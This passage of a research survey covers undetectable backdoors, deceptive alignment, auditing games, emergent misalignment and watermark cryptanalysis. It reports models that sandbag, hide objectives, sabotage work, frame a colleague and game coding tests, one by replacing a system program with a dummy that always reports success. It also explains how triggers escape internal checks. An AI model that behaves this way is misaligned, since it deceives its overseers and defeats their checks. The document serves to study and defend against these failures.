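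The result for output filters covers filters that run for longer than the model. For every harmless model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the harmless model's outputs. Neither the harmful model nor the filter can consult this standard. The proof constructs the standard along with the harmful model, so the result has little bearing on harms that people can readily recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to judge.

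Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI systems safe, but their theorems show only that no filter of this kind comes with a guarantee covering every possible model. The theorems also don't apply to a filter that reads the model's weights. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they respond that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts, through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. This is a reason to take the construction seriously, but it isn't evidence that any current model works like this.

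### Worst-case and average-case hardness

The theorems on explanations and circuits are worst-case results. They show that no efficient algorithm answers the question correctly for every network, but one might still do so for nearly all the networks people train. An average-case result shows that efficient algorithms fail on typical samples from a specified probability distribution.

Finding the largest group of mutual friends is NP-hard in general, yet known algorithms easily find a group planted among random friendships if it is large enough. The planted clique conjecture, which concerns smaller planted groups, doesn't follow from NP-hardness.

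Training a neural network is itself NP-hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. It also points out that this does not make every practical instance hard. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training two-layer networks is NP-hard even when each input has only two entries. Despite these worst-case results, engineers train networks with billions of weights.

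The comparison between training a network and auditing one has limits. Engineers succeed at training partly because they accept a low loss instead of insisting on the best possible weights, and they can enlarge the network when training goes badly. An auditor may also accept a circuit that is not the smallest, but has to work with the network as given. An auditor looking for a rare backdoor needs an answer that holds for every input, so one that holds for nearly all inputs is of little use.

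White-box undetectability is an average-case property because it concerns networks drawn from a specified distribution. For the cosine network, the lattice proof links the difficulty of typical instances to that of the hardest ones, but the results on explanations and circuits have no such link. The cosine network has only two layers, so a hard-to-find backdoor doesn't require a complicated network.

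Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Adolfi and colleagues defend such a focus, arguing that so little is known about the structure of trained networks that researchers should first find out what is possible without assuming any structure. They add that existing methods often return circuits that disagree with one another or fail to match the network, as one would expect if the problem were hard in practice. This is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because poor methods would also fail on an easy problem.

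One of their results rules out efficient algorithms that are correct on all but a small number of instances, which sounds closer to average-case hardness. In this area of theory, "small" normally means a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance. There are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit instances, so an algorithm could be wrong on far more than a polynomial number of them and still be right almost all the time. With that meaning of "small", the result doesn't rule out such an algorithm.

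Worst-case theorems matter more if the trainer is malicious, because Snoogle can choose which network to deliver. But Snoogle can't necessarily use a proof that hard networks exist to produce one that also does the bank's job. The undetectable backdoors do come with a procedure for producing them.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues obtained circuits with guarantees despite the hardness results. They require a circuit to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output on every input in a small neighbourhood, not just on sampled inputs. To check this, they join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network and run α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs. They start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, restoring it if the program cannot prove that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

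They compared this with the same procedure using ordinary tests on three sample images. For handwritten digits, 19.2% of the circuits found by testing matched the network throughout the neighbourhood. The shares were 46.5% for everyday objects, 27.6% for traffic signs and 9.5% for aircraft taxiing. The proved circuits matched in every case and were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 units instead of 12.6 for the digits. But each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for a circuit found by testing.

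These networks are tiny. The one for digits has 10,479 weights, and the layer sizes of the other three imply between about 117,000 and 273,000. They had between 8 and 72 components available for circuits. Verification is itself NP-hard, so each query had a 45-second search limit. The 31 removals took ten minutes, or about 20 seconds each. At that rate, a brute-force search of all 2.1 billion subsets would take more than 1,300 years.

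The greedy method is guaranteed to find a circuit with no removable parts only if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds under certain conditions. They also compute a lower bound on the size of any working circuit by searching for small sets of components whose removal breaks the network, since a working circuit must include at least one component from each such set. With 31 units there are only 4,991 sets of up to three to check. In some runs the greedy circuit met the bound exactly, so it was the smallest possible. Computing the bound is also NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well.

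The guarantee covers only small changes around particular images. For the digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 units, so they were hardly simpler than the network. The guarantee would not cover a trigger that changes part of an image substantially.

A model's structure can make even a complete audit feasible. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks whether a model's owner can remove an input without changing any decision. Checking a single removal is coNP-complete in general, which means that a "no" can be checked efficiently but may be hard to find. Simas nevertheless audited a digit classifier over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of its 16 inputs, each a block of the image with four possible values.

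The classifier is a decision tree, so each leaf corresponds to a box of allowed input values with a single prediction. Removing blocks is unsafe if two boxes with different predictions overlap on every remaining input, so comparing boxes covers all combinations of input values without trying each one. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every decision, but 15 were necessary over all combinations. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that agree everywhere else but receive different predictions. Ordinary training doesn't supply a neural network with a short list of boxes like this, so an auditor would have to find one.

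## Do definitions of planted flaws cover flaws that arise in training?

In every backdoor discussed so far, someone like Snoogle chose the hidden behaviour and could trigger it at will. But much of the worry in AI safety is about emergent flaws, which arise from training without anyone intending them or holding a key to them. For example, a model that learns to pass coding tests by tampering with them might go on to deceive people in other settings.

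A defence that withstands a deliberate attacker can be expected to withstand flaws that arise by accident in training only if the definition allows the attacker everything that training could do. Hardness results carry over less easily, because a proof that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor does not show that training would ever produce one.

### Backdoors and natural adversarial examples

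Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one kind of emergent flaw, natural adversarial examples, and argue that their backdoors differ from these in four ways:

- A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even if the honest training procedure never produces adversarial examples.
- Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, while a backdoor requires a key that only the trainer and the trainer's friends have.
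- A backdoor can be present even if the trainer proves that they followed the agreed procedure, as in the cosine network.
- A backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input. High-dimensional geometry implies that a random input with d entries is very likely to lie within a distance of order √d of one that gets a different answer. That network's backdoor needs a distance of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. For a million entries and ε = 0.25, this is about 32 instead of 1,000.

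The claim about keys doesn't hold for the cosine network, where people without the key can outperform the key holder. The √d figure is only the distance that geometry guarantees, and natural adversarial examples can be much closer.

The formal definition doesn't require these differences either, so an honestly trained classifier that anyone can fool can count as backdoored. In this limited sense, the 2022 definition already covers a flaw that arises in training, though it wasn't written to do so.

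### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, published alongside its 2024 paper on the defendability game, is a more ambitious attempt to connect the two threat models. It compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. It matches the parts of the two problems roughly as follows.

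| Defendability game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function f | A model that cooperates in all circumstances |
| Backdoored function f* | A deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x* | An input with clues that the model is no longer in training |
| Distribution of inputs | The training data |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Defender | The developer, who can monitor the model as it runs |

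The 2022 results suggest that a developer may be unable to tell whether a finished model is deceptive. But the defender in the game has the easier task of examining one input at a time, and a developer can do the same by monitoring a model in use.

The analogy seems at first to favour the developer. In the game, a defender with unlimited computing power can win if the two functions disagree on a fraction of inputs much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension. For a neural network, V is similar to the number of weights. Suppose a network has a billion weights and trains on a billion examples. A model that misbehaved on one input in 100 million would do so about ten times during training, and training would tend to correct it. Only rarer misbehaviour would survive, which the defender can catch.

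ARC does not trust this conclusion, because the game draws the trigger at random. The winning defence trains new models on samples so small that they will probably miss a random trigger. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, since it depends on how the model reasons about whether it is in training. A new model might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. Other methods that push a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour could fail too, if goal-directed deception is a simple and general strategy.

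Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences like the one for decision trees. A defender might recognise the internal steps by which a model works out whether it is in training. But they know of few such defences, and they give an example that defeats an obvious one, which is to look for a step that receives an unusual combination of values. One formula returns 1 if the last two entries of the input are both 1. A longer formula gives the same answer on every input except a row of 1s ending in a 0. On random inputs, every step of the longer formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so none looks unusual. The defender has to rewrite the formula before the trigger stands out. With 50 entries, the rewritten version has a part that outputs 1 on only about one random input in 560 trillion. The longer formula uses no cryptography, so a trigger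 can escape a simple internal check without it.

### Is training a fair stand-in for an adversary?

ARC describes a basic tension in its approach. If nothing constrains the adversary, it always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

An unconstrained adversary is probably too pessimistic a model of training. Hiding a behaviour from every efficient examiner would not normally lower the loss, so gradient descent would not generally favour it. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces cryptographic hiding on its own, and Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would produce the obfuscated program from their impossibility proof. They note that a trained network could still be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers struggle to understand even ordinary networks. This is a real obstacle, but a smaller one than cryptographic hiding because better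 tools could overcome it, whereas no efficient tool can uncover what a secure cryptographic construction hides.

Developers also know more than the defender in the impossibility proof, who loses only because the attacker's key is hidden. Developers have the training data and can record the whole training process. ARC suggests that this information might be enough to expose deception even in a network that nobody can read, and it proposes new versions of the game in which the defender also sees a record of the attacker's computation.

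The definitions also require a clean model for comparison, which may not exist for emergent flaws. Suppose that 30% of honest training runs produce a model with a hidden flaw. The 2022 definition compares Train with Backdoor, but here there is no Backdoor. Putting Train in both places makes the definition trivially true, because no examiner can distinguish a distribution from itself. The developer wants to know whether an examiner can separate the flawed 30% from the other 70%, but stating that question requires a definition of "flawed". The trainer's procedure determines which models count as backdoored, whereas nobody yet has a precise definition of deception.

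Secure mitigation has a similar problem, because it relies on correctly labelled examples. If the training signal caused the flaw by rewarding the wrong behaviour, a mitigator that uses the same signal could reproduce it. Eggen and colleagues claim that every trained network contains directions that an attacker can exploit as backdoors, even if nobody planted them. Their experiments cover only two types of image classifier, but if the claim is right, no clean reference exists for that kind of flaw either.

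There is also disagreement about how much planted backdoors reveal about deception. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models that standard safety training struggled to remove. One reader commented that malicious actors could easily cause such backdoors by poisoning training data, but that it is harder to argue they would arise naturally. A co-author defended the comparison with deception because the models' own reasoning was consistent with deceptive alignment, which an ordinary backdoor study would not have shown. That makes the planted models better imitations of deceptive ones, but it doesn't make such backdoors more likely to arise naturally.

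### Auditing games with planted flaws

Auditing games test detection in practice. One team plants a flaw in a language model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. As in a cryptographic game, there is a known right answer and a clear way to win. But the result applies only to the people and tools that took part.

Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers gave a model an objective related to reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams detected the objective.

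Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. The red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise their score by at least 10 percentage points on some task. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

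In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It classified one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. Taylor and colleagues point out that so few models can't give a reliable estimate of detection rates.

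The second phase did reveal one useful technique, which was to train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the task. This restored the model's full performance every time. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a different task, where the model was not underperforming, had little effect. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) also found that further training could reveal abilities that prompting could not. On a code-writing task, only training brought out the hidden ability of the paper's most resistant model.

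Games with human players are expensive, and the players can't repeat one once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they used two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

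The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had the suspect model continue many different text openings written by a second AI model. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only used its outputs.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from invented documents describing it, and the text-continuation tool succeeded on these models in more than 80% of runs. Others had learned it from example conversations, followed by training that penalised confessions. On these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse. The text-continuation tool probably worked well on the first group because a model trained on documents about its own flaw will reproduce similar documents when asked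 to continue a text. An emergent flaw would not usually come with such documents.

An audit can do much better when the model has not been trained in concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing procedure that Anthropic uses before releasing models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of the two benign ones.

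### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a flaw that spreads beyond what researchers trained. In 2025 Betley and others trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers had not planned.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more natural version. It trained models in its own coding environments with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the models learned to reward hack. They then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. The hacking was not entirely spontaneous, because the researchers had told the models about the hacks beforehand, in the prompt or through invented documents.

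In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with openly available models. In one version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing three ways to cheat on coding tests, then practised on coding problems where the cheats worked. Both Olmo models, with about 7 and 32 billion weights, learned to cheat, while both GPT-OSS models failed to, though they learned when the prompt described the cheats.

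The wider misbehaviour varied between models and tests. The Olmo models that learned from documents had average misalignment rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across six tests. The highest average came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, and that model averaged about 2.4% on the other five. For two of the four models, the documents alone raised the average before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. Some of the "emergent" misalignment may therefore come from the documents the researchers wrote.

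Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and the hints. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both models discovered cheats on their own, and GPT-OSS even replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The misalignment scores did not change when a model was told in the strongest terms never to cheat but was still rewarded for cheating.

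The choice of models doesn't seem to explain the result, since both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait and associate that trait with a malicious character. They also concede that their training may have been too short or too narrow. The three studies show that reward hacking sometimes leads to wider misalignment, but that this depends on details nobody yet understands well.

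### Hidden triggers without an attacker

Emergent misalignment can also behave like a backdoor. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the models were told to write the answer as a piece of Python text, the rates reached 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in training.

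In another experiment, fish recipes in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. A version of GPT-4o whose training data included 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when "fishing trip" replaced "road trip".

The trigger in these experiments came from a feature that the bad examples shared, and nobody designed it. There is no secret key, because anyone who mentions fishing can set off the behaviour. The behaviour is very different from that of ARC's deceptive model, since it requires no reasoning about whether training has ended. But it shows that ordinary training can produce something that fits the informal description of a backdoor, including a clean result on the standard tests.

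### Did methods validated on planted flaws work on emergent ones?

The evidence is thin and mixed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, and also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic's later tool *Petri* (2025) elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight from 14 leading models. But nobody knows how many flaws these models had in total, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the 7 out of 10.

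Yudelson and Ivanov's models are closer to a proper test, because their emergent flaw was known. They ran Petri on GPT-OSS 120b before and after training and found no significant difference, even though the trained model cheated far more often on coding tasks and often wrote "let's cheat" first. Petri may not have put the model in situations where it could cheat. On AuditBench's planted flaws, the agent did slightly worse with Petri, using its standard starting instructions, than with ordinary conversation (30.9% against 35.5%). Petri was therefore similarly weak on planted and emergent flaws, though two studies are limited evidence.

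Researchers disagree about whether planted flaws should be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise in training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they may be easier, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues warn that they may be harder, because a model that has learned to underperform directly need not write out reasoning that an auditor could read. Both could be right, since they have different detection methods in mind. Reading a model's reasoning would have caught GPT-OSS cheating, but Golechha and colleagues found that one Olmo model often cheated after writing out what looked like an honest attempt. This happened more when training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

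Planted and emergent flaws are most clearly alike in how they respond to further training. Taylor and colleagues could remove planted sandbagging by training on the task where it occurred, but not by training on other tasks. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the coding data. In both cases the flaw survived training that did not include the situations that triggered it, as the signature-based backdoor does when a bank trains the classifier further on ordinary loan applications. A developer who still has the original training data can search it for likely triggers, but the bank cannot learn Snoogle's signing key from its loan applications.

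## What does it mean for a watermark to be undetectable?

A developer can hide a watermark in a language model's output, so that anyone with the key can later check whether the model wrote a given text, such as a student's essay. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines what it means for nobody else to notice the watermark. Like the definition for backdoors, this one compares an altered object with a clean one. It avoids the problem of choosing a reference distribution because the clean object is the same model without the watermark, and the developer has a copy of it.

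### Steering the choice of tokens

A watermark can influence how each token is randomly picked from the model's probabilities, without changing the model's weights. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an early scheme in which the sampling program chooses a random set of "green" tokens before each pick and slightly raises their probabilities. The detector recomputes the same sets and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 130 is very probably watermarked.

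The scheme changes what the model writes. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1, and that only "floor" is green. The preceding text determines the green set, so "floor" is green every time someone repeats this prompt, and in a thousand repeats it will appear noticeably more than 300 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the effect on text quality negligible. Christ and colleagues reply that people use these models for so many purposes that any noticeable change is likely to harm some of those uses.

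### The definitions

Christ and colleagues describe a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. Setup generates a secret key. Wat takes the key and a prompt and returns a response. Detect takes the key and a text and returns "true" or "false", without access to the prompt or the model's probabilities. Researchers want such a scheme to have several properties, each preventing a different harm.

- Undetectability: no efficient adversary can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than negligible advantage. The adversary may send as many prompts as it has time for, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and can also query the original model. This protects users from a loss of quality, because any efficient test that measured a loss would also reveal the watermark.
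- Soundness: Detect has only a negligible chance of returning "true" on any text chosen independently of the key. This protects people from false accusations, which other kinds of detector have already caused among students, and more often among non-native writers of English.
- Completeness: Detect almost always returns "true" on a response from Wat, provided the model had enough freedom in choosing it. Otherwise generated text would pass as human.
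- Robustness: Detect still returns "true" after someone has changed a limited share of the text, so light editing doesn't erase the watermark.
- Unforgeability: no efficient user can produce a text that the detector attributes to the model but that the model did not write. This protects the developer from blame for somebody else's text.

Soundness covers people who write without any knowledge of the key, so it does not rule out forgery by someone who has collected thousands of watermarked responses and learned from them. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) shows how to prevent forgery by embedding a digital signature in the text, so that anyone can check the watermark but only the developer can create one.

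Unforgeability also conflicts with robustness. A detector that tolerates edits will still detect the watermark after someone changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a watermarked text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) therefore offers two detectors for the same text. One uses the secret key and tolerates edits, and the other is public and identifies which parts the model wrote.

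Christ and Gunn acknowledge that a watermark may not need to be undetectable, since users might accept visible changes if the text stayed good. They require undetectability anyway because nobody can measure quality across every use of a model, and indistinguishability preserves quality under every measure that can be computed efficiently.

### Sampling with a key

The 2023 scheme is easiest to follow if every token is 0 or 1. This assumption doesn't limit the scheme, because each of GPT-4's 100,277 tokens can be written as 17 bits and the program can choose one bit at a time.

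Suppose the key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each position in the response. If the model gives the token 1 a probability p, Wat outputs 1 when the key's number u for that position is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the output is 1 with probability exactly p, as in the original model. To someone without the key, a single response looks entirely normal.

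Detect gives each position a score of ln(1/u) if the token is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Here is an example with four tokens.

| Probability of 1 | Key number u | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.20 |

The total is 5.63. Text written without the key scores 1 per token on average, whatever its content, so four tokens would total 4 on average. The text 0111, written without the key, would score 1.66 here.

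Watermarked text scores higher because a 1 tends to coincide with a small u and a 0 with a large one. Its average score per position is 1.69 where the model was undecided between 0 and 1, and 1.33 where the model gave one of them a probability of 0.9. Where the model was certain, the average is exactly 1, the same as for ordinary text. Over 1,000 undecided positions, watermarked text averages 1,693 and ordinary text averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the model were 99% sure at every position, watermarked text would average only 1,056, which is too close to 1,000 for reliable detection.

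### Using the key more than once

A fixed list of numbers works for only one response. If Wat reused it, the same prompt would always get the same answer, and a user would notice. Schemes that guarantee the model's usual distribution only for single responses are called distortion-free. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) concludes that four well-known schemes, including the green-token scheme and a distortion-free one by Kuditipudi and others, are detectable. Christ and Gunn explain why a larger stock of lists doesn't help. The detector has to try every list, so the stock must be small enough for an efficient detector to search, and an efficient adversary can then collect enough responses to notice the repetition.

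Christ and colleagues generate the numbers with a pseudorandom function, F, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The number for position j is F(r, j), where r is a label that differs for every response. The detector needs r, but Wat can't just print it in the text.

The solution is to use the beginning of the response as the label r. Wat samples the first tokens normally until the model's choices contain λ bits of randomness, where λ is the security parameter. The watermark starts after those tokens. The text doesn't show where the label ends, so Detect tries every possible beginning of the text as r. It returns "true" if, for any of them, the rest of the text scores at least λ standard deviations above the average for ordinary text.

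The proof of undetectability replaces F with a truly random function. As long as no two responses have the same label, every number is then freshly random, and the responses have exactly the same distribution as the original model's. With λ = 100, the chance that a new response repeats one of a million earlier labels is at most 10⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. An adversary who could detect the real watermark could therefore distinguish F from a random function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so this scheme needs no stronger assumption than the signature-based backdoor.

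An adversary with unlimited time could still detect the watermark by trying every key on a modest number of responses. Christ and colleagues prove that this is true of every sound watermark whose key is not too long and that marks a non-negligible share of responses.

### Why the text needs entropy

No undetectable scheme can watermark the answer to a question that the model always answers with "Paris", because any change would show. Christ and colleagues measure the freedom in a response x by its empirical entropy,

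−log₂(probability that the model gives the response x to this prompt).

In the earlier example, "mat" has 0.7 bits and "roof" has 3.3. The bits of successive tokens add up.

At most 2ᵗ responses to a prompt can have t bits of empirical entropy or fewer. If a scheme watermarks a noticeable share of these responses, an adversary can estimate how often each one occurs and compare the frequencies with the original model's. The number of queries needed is roughly proportional to 2ᵗ, so a watermark is easy to detect on 10-bit responses but not necessarily on 100-bit ones.

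The definition uses the entropy of the particular response because the average over all responses can be high even when most responses have too little entropy to carry a watermark. For example, a model that returns an empty answer 99% of the time and 10,000 random bits otherwise has an average entropy of more than 100 bits, but its empty answers cannot carry a watermark.

Completeness then holds for a response of L binary tokens with at least (4/ln 2)·λ√L bits of empirical entropy. With λ = 100, this requires more than one bit per binary token unless L is at least 333,000, or nearly 20,000 GPT-4 tokens. Few responses are that long, and real text has far less entropy than coin flips. However, the constants in the proof are loose, and a designer could choose a lower threshold for the detector than for the label. The scheme should therefore work on shorter texts than the theorem covers.

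The scheme is also fragile because changing one token in the label makes F return unrelated numbers for the rest of the text. A second version takes a new label from the text each time enough further entropy has built up. This makes an excerpt with enough entropy detectable, but detecting the watermark in each stretch of text still requires its label to be unaltered.

### Pseudorandom codes

To tolerate edits, Christ and Gunn drop the label and hide a pattern in the random bits that drive the sampling. Suppose each binary token has a random bit x, and the model gives the token 1 probability p. If p is at most one half, the program outputs 1 with probability 2p when x = 1, and never when x = 0. For p = 0.3, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0, which average to the model's 0.3. A mirror-image rule covers larger p.

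The token then agrees with x with probability ½ plus the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 100% for p = 0.5, 80% for p = 0.3 and 51% for p = 0.99. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the random bits, which the detector can read without knowing p, and changing some of the words only adds more noise.

If the bits come from a pseudorandom code, the key holder can recognise them through the noise. The code produces strings called codewords, with two properties:

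- They are pseudorandom. Without the decoding key, no efficient adversary can tell any number of codewords from fresh random strings.
- They are error-correcting. With the key, the decoder recognises a codeword even after someone has flipped a share of its bits.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together because error correction normally relies on visible redundancy. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000, and the repetition makes the output easy to distinguish from random bits.

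### Hidden parity checks

Christ and Gunn hide the redundancy in secret parity checks. Each check names t positions in the codeword, such as 3, 17 and 40, and requires an even number of the bits there to be 1. The list of checks is the decoding key. The public key is a table of bits with one row per position, in which every column passes every check. To make a codeword, the encoder adds up a random selection of columns, recording for each row only whether the sum is odd or even, and flips a few bits at random. It then adds a fixed random string. Without this string, a text of all zeros would pass every check and trigger a false alarm.

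A random string passes about half the checks. If each check covers t bits and a share η of a codeword's bits are wrong, the codeword passes a share ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ of the checks. With 10% errors and t = 3, that is 76%. For a code with about 17,500 checks, the detection threshold is 58.7%, so at the same error rate a codeword is detected with t = 7 (60.5%) but not with t = 8 (58.4%).

A small t makes detection easier, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to find the checks by trying every set of t positions. A codeword of 18,432 bits has about 10¹² sets of three positions and 10²⁶ sets of seven. Christ and Gunn therefore let t grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the codeword. They point out that if t stays fixed as n grows, the search takes only polynomial time, so the code cannot be pseudorandom.

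Their proof uses two hardness assumptions. Learning Parity with Noise, a relative of Learning With Errors that uses only 0s and 1s, implies that the noisy sums of columns look random even to someone who has the table. The planted XOR assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell a random table from one with a hidden sparse check. The proof doesn't need the second assumption if the table is narrow enough to be almost perfectly random despite the checks, but then Learning Parity with Noise has to be hard even for adversaries who take about 2 to the power √n steps, up to a constant in the exponent.

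An early version of the paper contained two mistakes. First, it assumed that the planted XOR problem is hard when the number of samples is proportional to n, but an anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem refutes this. Christ and Gunn switched to fewer samples, and all their results still held. Second, they claimed robustness for long responses containing several codewords, but overlooked that the errors in one codeword could depend on the other codewords. They fixed this by masking each codeword with a random string.

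### The first cryptanalysis

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang et al., December 2025) presents three attacks on the parity-check code. All three assume the attacker has the public key, which the code's definition allows. A developer who kept that key private would not face the attacks in this form.

One of the two attacks that break undetectability recovers some of the secret checks by looking for t rows of the public table that add up to zero. It lists sums of about t/2 rows from the top half of the table, does the same for the bottom half, and looks for matches between the two lists, which avoids trying every set of t rows. With a few checks, the attacker can run the detector.

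The other attack exploits a shortcut in generating keys. The procedure fills the first 1% of the rows at random and builds every other row by adding up t − 1 of these. With n = 2¹⁷ and t = 3, there are only about 859,000 possible combinations for 130,000 rows, so thousands of pairs of rows are identical. At a 10% error rate, the codeword bits for two identical rows agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random bits.

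The third attack breaks robustness. The attacker works out which bits the encoder flipped, then changes only the others, so that the attacker's errors add to the encoder's instead of partly cancelling them.

With the sparsest keys, where t = 3 or 4, detecting the watermark takes about 2²² operations, or four million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. For text, Wang and colleagues estimate that the faster detection attack takes about 2⁹⁴ operations at t = 14, while the attack on robustness takes about 2⁷³ whatever t is. Cryptographers usually aim for 2¹²⁸. The image watermark that Wang and colleagues attacked, which Gunn, Zhao and Song built on the same code, used t = 3 in most cases. Its designers suggested t = 7 for cryptographic undetectability, but even then detection takes about 2⁴⁵ operations, or eleven hours at a billion per second.

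Wang and colleagues tested the detection attacks with 128 keys on a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek language model and on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. At t = 3, the check-recovery attack detected the watermark in 61% of text cases and 93% of image cases, and the identical-rows attack detected it in 100% and 96%. Neither attack produced a false positive. The attacks also worked on a small Qwen language model and an older version of Stable Diffusion.

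The text results have limited practical meaning because the watermark barely worked on readable text, which had too little entropy to carry it. The detector did not find the watermark at ordinary settings of the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. At a temperature of 1.4 it detected the watermark in 60% of outputs, but the model was already mixing languages mid-text. The attacks ran at 1.8, where the output was close to unreadable. The high temperature caused this, since the watermark does not change the model's output distribution.

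### Parameters, not the definition

The attacks did not refute the definition, because an attacker who detects the watermark wins exactly the game it describes, without needing a power or a kind of break that the definition leaves out. They also did not refute the hardness assumptions, which concern what happens as n grows. When t grows with log n and the encoder flips a fixed share of the bits, the running time of all three attacks grows faster than any polynomial in n. In the image watermark, the share of flipped bits shrinks as n grows, so the attack on robustness takes only on the order of n³ operations even if t grows.

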